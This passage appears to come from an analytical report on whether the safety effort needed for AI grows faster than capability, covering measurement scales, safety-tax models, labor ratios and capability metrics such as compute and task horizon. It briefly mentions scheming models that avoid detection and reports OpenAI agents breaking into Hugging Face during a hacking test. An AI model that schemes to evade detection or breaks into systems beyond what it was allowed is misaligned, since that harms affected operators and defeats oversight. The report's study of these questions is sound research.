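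Loftus objected that the researchers care about the quality of the stored information, which the share of correct answers reflects only through some unknown increasing function. He drew four such functions. The second condition still showed faster forgetting under two of them, but it showed the same rate under another and slower forgetting under the last.

Suppose, for example, that correct answers fall from 95 to 90 percent in the first condition and from 70 to 60 percent in the second. The second drop is twice as large in percentage points. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), the drops are about 0.75 and 0.44, so forgetting is faster in the first condition. Log-odds are a fairly common choice. They correspond to an S-shaped link between ability and score, and the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a link of that general shape.

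One kind of result, which Loftus called a crossover, holds under any increasing function. In a crossover, the ranking of the two conditions depends on the level of the other factor, as it would if the first condition gave better recall after 5 seconds and worse recall after 20. Partial knowledge of the function also helps. If scores are known to level off as quality improves, then two curves that spread apart toward higher scores must also spread apart in quality, and only curves that converge there remain ambiguous. Similarly, a curve that is convex after a concave rescaling must have been convex before it, but one that is not convex afterward could have been either. An S-shaped function whose exact form is unknown supports neither inference, because it bends upward over one range and downward over another.

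That last case is awkward for AI benchmarks, where weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list scales with floors and ceilings among the situations in which such effects appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale.

Education researchers in the United States wanted to know whether the gap in reading scores between Black and white children widens in the first years of school. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) transformed the scores from two large surveys in ways that kept every child's rank. In one survey, transformations they considered plausible reversed the gap's growth from kindergarten to third grade. In the other, they greatly reduced it.

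Almost no conclusion about the test-score gap held under every order-preserving transformation of the scale, plausible or not. Bond and Lang later described the results as ranging from a small gap in kindergarten that declines afterward to no gap at first and a growing one later. The claim about safety requirements has a closely similar problem. Judging whether a gap widens requires comparing differences at different points on a test scale, and judging whether each step in capability requires more safety work than the last requires the same kind of comparison on a capability scale.

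### Program size and programming effort

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether effort grows more than in proportion to the size of a program. They usually fit the power law

$$\text{Effort} = a \cdot \text{Size}^{\,b},$$

in which b is the elasticity. A value above 1 means diseconomies of scale, so that large programs cost more per unit of size, and a value below 1 means economies of scale. COCOMO, a cost model that Barry Boehm published in 1981, uses exponents of 1.05, 1.12 and 1.20 in its basic version. The lowest is for small teams on familiar work and the highest for software that has to fit tight constraints from hardware and regulations. Making a program ten times larger multiplies the effort by about 11, 13 or 16.

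Other researchers did not consistently find these values. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight were below 1, which implies that larger projects are more efficient. In Jørgensen and Kitchenham's experience, most practitioners believe the opposite.

Program size can be measured in lines of code or in function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. Suppose bigger programs need more code per function point, so that lines of code grow as the 1.2 power of function points. An elasticity of 0.9 with respect to lines then becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 with respect to function points. The same projects would show economies of scale when measured in lines of code and diseconomies when measured in function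 points.

The published re-analyses, however, mostly addressed other questions, including the form of the curve. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two camps with a model in which productivity rises up to some best project size and falls beyond it, so that either camp could be right depending on a project's size. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, report that this best size varied widely across nine data sets. They also review Kitchenham's analysis of twelve data sets, in which most exponents did not differ significantly from 1, and an analysis by Hu that favored a quadratic curve.

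Briand and colleagues were not persuaded by Hu, who had not checked for outliers and had pooled eight data sets that counted effort and lines of code inconsistently. He had also rejected the straight line partly because of one set of 15 projects, while discounting a contrary result from another set because it had only 15. Their own study of 64 projects found economies of scale, although a straight line was also plausible, and larger teams were much less productive. Banker, Chang and Kemerer (1994), in *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*, had found both economies and diseconomies across 11 data sets. Comstock, Jiang and Davies still saw no consensus when they built their own model in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*.

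Jørgensen and Kitchenham traced much of the disagreement to noise. An analyst can predict the logarithm of effort from the logarithm of size, or predict size from effort and then invert the result. If the points lay exactly on a line, the two methods would give the same exponent. With scattered points they give

$$b_{\text{direct}} = r\,\frac{s_E}{s_S}, \qquad b_{\text{inverted}} = \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{s_E}{s_S}, \qquad \frac{b_{\text{direct}}}{b_{\text{inverted}}} = r^2,$$

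where r is the correlation between the two logarithms and s_E and s_S are their standard deviations. When the standard deviations are equal and r is 0.8, which is not unusual for software data, the direct method gives 0.8 and the inverted one gives 1.25.

To test this on data with a known answer, they simulated 3,000 projects whose effort was exactly proportional to size, then added random errors of about 10 percent to both measurements. The direct method gave an exponent of 0.80 and the inverted method 1.25, although the true value was 1. Dropping the quarter of projects with the least effort, as a company might if it didn't track small jobs, lowered the direct estimate to 0.55. The assumed errors are realistic, since pairs of people counting function points differed by a median of 12 percent in one study they cite.

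Only two of the ten data sets gave consistent answers in both directions, probably only because they were too small to rule out a straight line. One of the others showed significant economies of scale in one direction and significant diseconomies in the other. Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) describes the same reversal in a set of projects measured in function points.

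This precedent therefore supports the second position less directly than the other two do. Lines of code and hours of work both have a true zero, so the elasticity had a definite meaning, but researchers still couldn't establish whether it was above 1. For AI, this is a reason not to take a low measured elasticity at face value. Capability scores contain error, and error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted slope, so a direct regression of safety effort on capability could make a superlinear requirement look proportional.

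### Scales on which laws are simple

Defenders of the convexity claim can reasonably reply that scientists do not treat every relabelling of a scale as equally good. A 3-meter rod and a 4-meter rod laid end to end are 7 meters long. If rods were measured by the square of their length, 9 and 16 would combine to make 49. The squared scale still ranks rods in the same order, but every law involving length would need a correction.

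Temperature is a closer analogy because its scale was once in doubt. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, since the two liquids expand at different rates. Physicists looked for a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid, rather than treating the spacing of temperatures as a matter of taste, and found one in absolute temperature. The best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the ratio of two absolute temperatures, and the pressure of a thin gas at constant volume is very nearly proportional to absolute temperature.

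Even so, physicists chose the scale partly for convenience. The first absolute scale Lord Kelvin proposed in 1848 was in effect the logarithm of the one he later adopted. Both scales rank temperatures in the same order, and neither depends on a choice of liquid. Physicists kept the later scale because it made the laws simpler.

The critics in psychology and education allowed for this reply. Loftus considered his warning unnecessary wherever a theory specifies exactly how the score relates to the underlying quantity. His example was signal detection theory, which converts a person's hits and false alarms into a measure of sensitivity called d′. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang used a measure from outside the test, replacing each score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale the gap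 at first appeared to grow rapidly, but after they corrected for measurement error it was large and roughly constant.

The reply works for AI safety only if somebody can justify a capability scale without mentioning safety effort. Otherwise the simplest choice would be to measure capability by R itself, which makes every requirement a straight line. The scale would also have to simplify several relationships at once, as absolute temperature does. For instance, it might give simple laws relating capability to training compute, success on tasks, and economic value. If each of these relationships became simple on a different scale, simplicity would be no reason to choose one scale over the others.

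An additive scale for capability is harder to find, because nobody has a way to combine two AI systems into one whose capability is the sum of theirs, as laying rods end to end adds their lengths. Two systems that can each do a one-hour task don't combine into one that can do a two-hour task. Effort is additive in both researcher-years and dollars, but that doesn't settle which unit to use, because the two units gave curves of opposite shapes in the hiring example.

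An outside anchor of the kind Bond and Lang used looks more promising, though the choice of anchor matters a great deal. One could replace each capability score with the damage a failure might do, to study how safety costs grow with the stakes, or with the value of the work the system can perform, to study whether developers can afford those costs. The two curves might well have different shapes even though both would be correct.

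The reply can also succeed without singling out one scale. By the curvature formula, a requirement is convex on every scale for which g″/g′ is less than R″/R′, so defenders of convexity need only show that every defensible scale meets this condition. In the opening example, R″/R′ is about 0.069 per index point. A scale that grows by half with every ten points has a g″/g′ of about 0.041, so the requirement is convex on that scale. Task length has a g″/g′ of 0.139, twice the limit, so anyone who wants to call the requirement convex without naming a scale has to explain why task length is a poor measure of capability.

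## The case for measuring capability and safety in the same input

The amount of safety work required per unit of capability depends on the scale used to measure capability. One can instead ask how much a developer must spend on safety for each dollar, or each unit of compute, it spends on capability. Both axes of the graph then use the same unit, so capability doesn't have to be measured in index points or hours of task length.

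The three systems in the report's opening example needed 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years of safety work. Suppose the two laboratories look up how many researcher-years went into making the systems capable. The table gives three possible answers and the safety tax that follows from each.

| Capability work (researcher-years) | Safety tax | Elasticity of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 150, 225 | 10%, 13.3%, 17.8% | 1.71 |
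| 100, 200, 400 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 1 |
| 100, 300, 900 | 10%, 6.7%, 4.4% | 0.63 |

Both laboratories have to accept whichever row is true, because it contains neither of the scales they disagreed about. In general, let K be the investment in capability, C = f(K) the capability it buys, and R(C) the required safety effort. Required safety effort as a function of investment is then R(f(K)). Any relabeling of capability changes both f and R, but the two changes cancel, so R(f(K)) stays the same.

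The safety tax is now T = R/K, the required safety investment divided by capability investment. It rises with K exactly when the elasticity of R with respect to K is above 1, so "superlinear" means in practice that the tax is rising. Convexity means that the marginal tax is rising, where the marginal tax is the extra safety investment needed for one more unit of capability investment. The marginal tax can rise while the tax itself falls, as can happen when a developer needs a large standing team from the start.

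### Safety tax functions

Some safety problems have solutions that are easy to apply once found. Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could keep using them in much larger buildings. For such once-and-done problems, required safety investment levels off, and the tax shrinks toward zero as investment in capability continues. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each new layer of infrastructure gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals but take up a little capacity in every message, and many individual security flaws can be fixed completely.

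Required safety investment can keep growing indefinitely while the safety tax (safety investment as a percentage of capability investment) falls. Suppose required safety investment grows as the square root of capability investment. When capability investment rises from 100 to 10,000, safety investment rises only from 10 to 100, so the tax falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Investment in a technology can differ by orders of magnitude between its early and late years, so logarithmic axes are useful. Since ln R = ln T + ln K, a constant tax appears as a 45-degree line, and a higher tax as a higher line. The tax is rising wherever the requirement curve is steeper than 45 degrees.

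There are reasons to expect the tax to rise to a peak and then fall to a steady level. A technology too weak to do much harm needs hardly any safety work. As it becomes more powerful, developers have to pay for research into how to build it and make it safe, as well as for applying what they find. Once nothing important is left to learn about either, they pay only to apply known methods, and the tax levels off. In this invented example, investment is cumulative and in billions of dollars.

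| Capability investment | Required safety investment | Safety tax | Average elasticity since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 |

An observer who had seen only the first three rows would correctly call the requirement superlinear over that period, but would be wrong to extend the trend, since the tax is about to drop. The marginal tax can also be much higher than the average. Raising capability investment by 90 billion dollars, from 10 billion to 100 billion, takes another 39.5 billion of safety investment. That is a marginal tax of 44 percent for developers who previously needed to spend only 5 percent.

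The peak is only a plausible guess. A technology might have several peaks, or it might have none above its long-run level if safety researchers finished their work before engineers finished making the technology efficient.

Each curve of this kind represents one safety standard, or fixed level of risk, and stricter standards give higher curves. If governments and companies will only accept a 10 percent tax, the curves that a 10 percent line crosses show how much risk they would be taking at each stage. The curves are close together when safety is mostly a matter of adding backups, because each extra backup greatly reduces risk, and farther apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

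### The safety-performance model

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a model in which the elasticity can be worked out exactly. Developers compete to build an AI system. Each buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety, X_s, and performance, X_p. Performance p and safety s follow

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

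A and B are productivity factors, and α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves results. The quantity s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 99 means a 99 percent chance of no disaster. The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a plainer account of the model, explains that θ is included because a simple AI system should be easier to make safe than an advanced one.

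To find the requirement at a fixed standard, hold s constant and solve for safety compute:

$$X_s = \left(\frac{s}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} p^{\,\theta/\alpha}.$$

Then replace p with the compute that produced it:

$$X_s = \left(\frac{s}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} B^{\,\theta/\alpha}\, X_p^{\,\beta\theta/\alpha}.$$

The elasticity of required safety compute is therefore θ/α with respect to performance and βθ/α with respect to capability compute. If α = β = 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles what it produces. With θ = 0.8, the two elasticities are 1.6 and 0.8. The next table starts from 100 units of capability compute and 10 of safety compute.

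| Performance | Capability compute | Required safety compute | Safety compute per unit of performance | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 400 | 30.3 | 15.2 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 91.9 | 23.0 | 5.7% |

The safety requirement grows superlinearly with performance but sublinearly with capability compute, because the compute needed to improve performance grows even faster than the safety requirement.

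Suppose somebody reports performance as P = p^k instead of p. The equations keep their form, with β replaced by kβ and θ by θ/k. The elasticity with respect to performance is therefore divided by k, but the elasticity with respect to compute does not change, because k cancels in the product (kβ)(θ/k).

| Reported performance | β | θ | Elasticity in performance | Elasticity in capability compute |
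|---|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| p² | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| p⁴ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The formula for a developer's chance of winning the competition must also be converted when the units change. That chance is the developer's share of total performance, p_i/Σp_j, so two developers with performances of 3 and 1 have chances of 75 and 25 percent. If an analyst switched to squared performance, 9 and 1, but left the formula alone, the leader's chance would rise to 90 percent, and the model would describe a different contest. Changing the formula to P_i^(1/k)/ΣP_j^(1/k) restores 75 and 25 percent. The contest also makes p less arbitrary than an index score, because the ratio of two developers' p values is the odds that one beats the other.

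The elasticity in compute also determines the model's main policy result. Jensen and colleagues claim that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Multiplying both sides by β/α gives βθ/α > 1, which is the condition for a rising safety tax.

Multiplying both capability compute and safety compute by c keeps their ratio the same but multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α−βθ). With θ = 0.8, quadrupling all compute multiplies the odds by about 1.15, so a 1 percent chance of disaster falls to 0.87 percent. With θ = 1.2, it multiplies them by 0.87, and the chance rises to about 1.15 percent. Expensive compute makes developers buy less for both purposes, which lowers the risk when θ = 1.2 and raises it when θ = 0.8.

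The condition is easy to get backwards. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses it, although the abstract and equations are consistent, and *Safety and performance with competing managers* makes a similar mistake about which kind of compute must grow faster. The result also lacks a proof. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically at a finite set of parameter values, and the claim held at all of them, whether any developer could cause a disaster or only the winner could.

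The model does not provide values for its parameters. Jensen and colleagues had good grounds for a power law in performance, since many experiments have found that neural networks improve with compute in roughly this way, but for safety they had only results on a few benchmarks. They also allow θ to be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. The case for a common input is that it turns a dispute about scales into a question with an answer, whether βθ/α is above 1, although we may not be able to find that answer.

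### Labor for the same step in capability

Researchers can make the same comparison without assuming power laws. Pick two systems, one more capable than the other. Let L_c be the cognitive labor, human or artificial, that it takes to advance capability from the weaker to the stronger. Let L_a be the labor it takes to advance alignment from the point where the weaker system is safe to the point where the stronger one is. A developer that gives a share f of its labor to safety keeps up as long as

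$$\frac{L_a}{L_c} \le \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

At 5 percent of labor, the limit is 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. The comparison doesn't require measuring how far apart the two systems are, because both kinds of labor cover the same step. AI assistants that speed up the two kinds of research equally don't affect the ratio either.

The amount of labor per step still matters, because alignment may require a minimum amount. Suppose it takes 1,000 researcher-years to make the stronger system safe. If reaching that system takes 95,000 researcher-years of capability work, a developer that spends 5 percent of its labor on safety will have done 5,000 researcher-years of safety work by then. If it takes only 950, the developer will have done 50. Rapid progress is therefore more dangerous when it happens because each step takes little labor than when it happens because labor has become abundant.

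The labor requirements for capability and safety probably move together to some extent. If small experiments and theory don't reliably predict how large systems behave, both kinds of research will need more labor, and the ratio between the two requirements will change less than either one does. But if intelligence had a simple core that somebody could work out from first principles, capability might improve suddenly without a matching advance in safety.

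Capability researchers get better feedback than alignment researchers. They can try an idea on an existing system and see whether it works, while alignment researchers often have to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. Scheming is also hard to study because a scheming model tries to avoid detection. Alignment researchers' disadvantage may shrink over time, since much safety research doesn't require a model that is actually scheming. Researchers can inspect a model's internals, or train a model to misbehave and test their defenses on it. Capability researchers may also have to run slower experiments as they train systems for longer tasks.

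Optimists add that each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor. The successor's work is harder to judge, but more capable AIs can also put more labor into judging it. If that's right, the ratio of alignment labor to capability labor need not rise. But the argument assumes that the first generation is trustworthy. Even then, a 1 percent chance of failure at each handover becomes about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure over 50 handovers.

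Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a period in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. Its "deference-goodness tax" compares the effort needed to keep those systems safe to rely on at a given level of capability with the effort needed to reach that level. The post suggests that the tax could be negligible if researchers find scalable methods before handing over the work, or could be ten times the capability effort. It would vary as capability rose, and a developer could lower it by accepting more risk. According to the post, the tax should eventually become small, though the total up to that point might be substantial.

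The tax is ultimately a delay. Suppose a developer with a fixed amount of compute could take the next step in capability in four months if it did nothing else. A 50 percent tax adds two months and a tenfold tax adds 40. A rival with no tax still takes four months, so the careful developer needs a lead as long as the delay or some way to slow the rival down. Redwood Research tentatively gives a better than 90 percent chance that AIs would manage with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, provided the initial handover went well.

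According to the post, safety research is also likely to depend more on thinking, and less on compute, than capability research does. The tax would then be higher when measured in labor than in compute, so using the same input for both still requires deciding which input to use. Time and labor aren't fully interchangeable either. A hundred thousand AIs working at human speed could supply 5,000 researcher-years in 18 days, but that doesn't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

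### Moving prices and mixed costs

As algorithms improve, a unit of compute yields more capability, which raises B in the safety-performance model. If B doubles while capability compute stays the same, performance doubles. With the values used above, the required safety compute then roughly triples, and so does the tax.

Algorithmic progress can badly distort an elasticity estimated from several generations of systems. Suppose the true elasticity in compute is 0.8, each generation uses four times as much capability compute as the last, and better algorithms raise B by half each time. Performance then triples per generation, and required safety compute grows by a factor of 3^1.6, or 5.8. An analyst who compares the growth in the two compute figures will get an elasticity of 1.27 and conclude that the requirement is superlinear. If better safety methods also raise A by half each generation,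 the analyst will get 0.68 instead.

One remedy is to fix a date and estimate what each level of capability, and the safety it requires, would cost with that day's methods. The curve then has a definite shape, but most of its points are hypothetical, since nobody rebuilds old systems at current prices or knows the price of future ones. The curve also describes only that date, and developers deciding how much to set aside for safety over the next five years need a forecast of how A and B will change.

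Another problem is that total investment includes compute for both research and running the system. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute to build a system and 300 for safety research on it, and monitoring adds 10 percent to the compute needed to run it. If customers use 500 units, the tax is 350/1,500, or 23 percent. If they use 10,000, it is 1,300/11,000, or 12 percent. The system is equally capable in both cases, so the tax depends on how much people use it as well as on what it can do.

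Running costs can also be very uneven. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes that developers reserve expensive precautions for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. Making 0.1 percent of actions a hundred times more expensive adds roughly 10 percent to the total. Developers could confine dangerous work to a small part of their systems, much as companies let only a few employees use the bank account. But if greater capability meant that 1 percent of actions needed the same precautions, the added cost would rise tenfold, to roughly 100 percent, even though the precautions cost the same per action.

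Some work also belongs on both sides of the ratio, such as training on people's ratings, which makes a model both more useful and better behaved. Suppose a developer spends 100 units purely on capability, 10 purely on safety, and 20 on training that serves both. The tax is 8 percent if the shared work counts as capability and 30 percent if it counts as safety. A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the related point that alignment work might improve a system's usefulness on average, which some would call a negative tax, even while building a safe transformative AI remained harder than building one regardless of safety.

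### Inputs and harm

The required safety tax describes what a developer would have to invest to meet the standard, not what competing developers will do. Lowering the tax may not make them safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Robert Trager on an interactive model of AI competition, imagines a breakthrough that lets developers align many systems with little loss of performance. The required tax falls at every level of capability, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The companies have used the breakthrough to build more capable and riskier systems, because a more cautious company would have lost ground to its rivals.

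In Modeling Cooperation's model, better safety methods do reduce risk when companies already perform at a level they can hardly exceed, because the companies can't turn those methods into more performance.

The elasticity of 0.8 also comes from holding the chance of a disaster constant. Jensen and colleagues include a cost that each developer pays if a disaster happens, but that cost doesn't grow with performance. If it did, a fixed level of risk would require the chance of a disaster to fall as performance rose. Suppose damage grows as p^δ. When disasters are unlikely, expected damage is approximately p^δ/s, so keeping it constant requires s to grow as p^δ as well. Putting that into the equation for safety compute gives

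$$X_s \propto p^{\,(\theta+\delta)/\alpha} \propto X_p^{\,\beta(\theta+\delta)/\alpha}.$$

With the earlier values, the elasticity in compute is 0.8 + δ. If damage doesn't depend on performance, δ is zero and the tax falls as before. If damage grows in proportion to performance, the elasticity is 1.8 and the tax rises steeply. The tax rises whenever δ is above 0.2, the value at which doubling performance makes a disaster only about 15 percent more damaging. Two analysts who agree about every compute figure could still disagree about whether the tax rises, because they expect different amounts of damage from a failure.

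## Whether any capability scale deserves preference

Nobody has measured how fast the potential damage from AI systems is growing, so testing the claim requires plotting safety effort against some other measure of capability. Because the available measures grow at very different rates, the same record of effort can look superlinear against a slow-growing measure and sublinear against a fast-growing one.

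### What a unit means on each scale

Training compute is the easiest scale to interpret because it counts operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy better ones. Training costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5-fold a year, because computation has become cheaper.

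Equal amounts of compute don't produce equally capable models, though. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text it learns from. By that rule, Meta's Llama 3-8B, released in April 2024, took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon-180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi had released seven months earlier. Epoch AI scores Llama at 116 on its capabilities index and Falcon at 112. The difference is within the margin of error, but using five times the compute didn't make Falcon more dangerous.

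Percentage points on a benchmark each represent the same number of solved problems, but they can add different amounts of danger. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts to break into a computer network, and each attempt is independent. Over 100 attempts, it has about a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once. If its success rate rises to 10 percent, a break-in over 100 attempts is almost certain, so a rise from 10 to 90 percent adds very little danger. For an attacker who gets only one attempt, the rise from 10 to 90 percent matters far more than the rise from 1 to 10.

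Expressing a score as the odds of success removes the ceiling at 100 percent. A score of 90 percent means 9 successes per failure, and a score of 99 percent means 99 successes per failure. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore multiplies the odds by 11, and so does going from 1 to 10 percent. These two gains are the same size on a log-odds scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends log-odds to many benchmarks at once. Rearranging its formula gives

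$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b),$$

where p is the expected score of model m on benchmark b. One index point is thus a fixed step in log-odds on any given benchmark, but the size of the step depends on the benchmark's slope α_b. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Ten index points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

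Epoch AI fits the index by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the benchmark scores. It requires the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, then applies the two anchor scores. These conventions fix only the zero and the size of a point. The relative spacing of the models comes from the benchmark scores and the assumption that log-odds are a linear function of capability.

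That assumption doesn't make C the only possible scale. If A = e^C and B = e^D, the formula becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{A_m}{B_b}\right)^{\alpha_b},$$

which predicts exactly the same scores. An analyst could publish A instead of C, and no benchmark result could show which was right. Effort that grows exponentially with C follows a power law in A, so it may be convex on one scale and concave on the other.

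The index is also a limited guide to danger. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field, which would be a serious omission if that field were biology or hacking. The margin of error is wide too. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, covers 6.4 points, or more than five months of progress at recent rates.

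Task horizon comes from a similar equation, because the curve that METR fits uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If h is the horizon and t the length of the task, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, an 80 percent chance of success. The horizon takes the place of A in the previous equation, and its logarithm takes the place of C. The main difference is that METR ties the difficulty of tasks to human time, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from how models score.

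An hour of horizon is therefore an hour of work by someone new to the job, rather than by an expert who knows it well. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. The times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

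Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and few tasks in which a single mistake has serious consequences. The last two are especially relevant to how dangerous a system is, since an AI system trying to cause harm would often face opponents and might get only one chance.

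Revenue measures how much customers rely on AI, so it is a rough guide to exposure, but it leaves out systems that nobody has bought. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability that no customer had paid for.

Potential damage is the closest of these scales to what people fear. Damage in dollars and damage in lives both have a true zero, but putting them on one axis requires a price for a life. Potential damage also depends on what a developer gives the model access to. Its growth rate is a matter of judgment, whereas researchers can estimate the growth of compute and task horizons from records.

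### One requirement on every scale

Suppose, purely as an example, that the safety effort an AI developer needs doubles every year, from 10 researcher-years to 20, 40 and 80. If effort grows by a factor of a each year and a capability measure x grows by a factor of g, then

$$R = R_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{b}, \qquad b = \frac{\ln a}{\ln g},$$

where R₀ and x₀ are the starting values and b is the elasticity. The growth rate for compute is Epoch AI's. For task horizon, the table assumes a doubling every four months, which is the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart. The revenue figure is roughly OpenAI's growth from 2024 to 2025. The rates for success odds and potential damage are invented.

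| Capability scale | Growth per year | Elasticity if effort doubles yearly | Elasticity if effort grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Task horizon | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Revenue | 3⅓ times | 0.58 | 1.91 |
| Success odds on one benchmark | 2 times | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Potential damage | 3 times | 0.63 | 2.10 |

When effort doubles every year, it is both sublinear and concave in compute, task horizon and revenue. For instance, if compute goes from 1 to 5 to 25 over two years, effort goes from 10 to 20 to 40 researcher-years. Effort therefore rises by 2.5 researcher-years per added unit of compute in the first year and by 1 in the second.

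On an index that rises 15 points a year, the same effort is convex. It takes 0.67 researcher-years per point in the first year and 1.33 in the second, doubling every 15 points. The index has no true zero, so the table can't give a meaningful elasticity for it. The 15-point rate is a round figure between two current estimates. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

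If success odds also double every year, effort is exactly proportional to the odds but a steeply convex function of the benchmark score. The next table assumes that 10 researcher-years are enough for a model that scores 50 percent.

| Benchmark score | Odds | Required effort (researcher-years) | Effort per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 2 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 | 100 |
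| 99.9% | 999 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

When the benchmark score rises from 90 to 99 percent, an increase of one tenth, required effort rises 11-fold. Effort per unit of odds stays constant, because the odds also rise 11-fold, from 9 to 99. Somebody who looked only at the score would conclude that safety was becoming impossibly demanding.

Real odds often grow faster than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but the odds rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. At those rates, the odds would grow about sixfold and ninefold in a year. OpenAI cautions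 that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which could explain part of the change.

Benchmarks can differ even more widely. With the slopes that Epoch AI reports, a 15-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of success by 3.3 on WeirdML and by 23 on ARC-AGI. Effort that doubles over the same period has an elasticity of 0.58 against the odds on WeirdML and 0.22 against the odds on ARC-AGI, so the odds of success are a separate scale for each benchmark.

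### Effort has to outgrow the fastest measure

If required effort grows tenfold a year, it is superlinear on every ratio scale in the table. Since b is above 1 exactly when a is greater than g, effort is superlinear on every measure in a set of growing ratio measures only if it grows faster than the fastest-growing one. It is sublinear on all of them if it grows more slowly than the slowest-growing one.

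Between those limits, whether safety effort grows faster than capability depends on how capability is measured. Effort that grew fourfold a year would have an elasticity of 1.15 against revenue, 0.86 against compute and 0.67 against task horizon. An investor would therefore see safety budgets growing faster than sales, while an engineer comparing the same budgets with task length would see efficiency improving.

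The rule requires a list of acceptable measures. Squared compute is also a ratio scale, and it grows 25-fold a year, so even effort that grew tenfold a year would be sublinear on it. Higher powers of compute grow faster still, so no finite growth rate in effort exceeds them all. Anyone who says the requirement is superlinear "however one measures capability" therefore has to explain why squared compute doesn't count. They could reasonably answer that nobody has a use for it. It's harder to say that about task horizon, which is the fastest-growing of the widely used measures and so the hardest test of the claim.

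A change in the growth rate of the capability measure also bends the curve. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models improved by about 6 index points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose progress switched from 6 points a year to 14 while required effort kept doubling annually. In the last slow year, effort would rise from 10 to 20 researcher-years, or 1.67 per point. In the first fast year, it would rise from 20 to 40, or 1.43 per point. The curve would look concave around the switch, even though it was convex on either side and effort grew at the same rate throughout.

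All these curves follow effort over calendar time, so they match the requirement R(C) only if safety methods stay the same.

### How much the horizon's growth rate matters

Estimates of how fast task horizons grow vary by nearly a factor of nine. The spread comes from differences in the period, the tasks, and what researchers allow the model to do.

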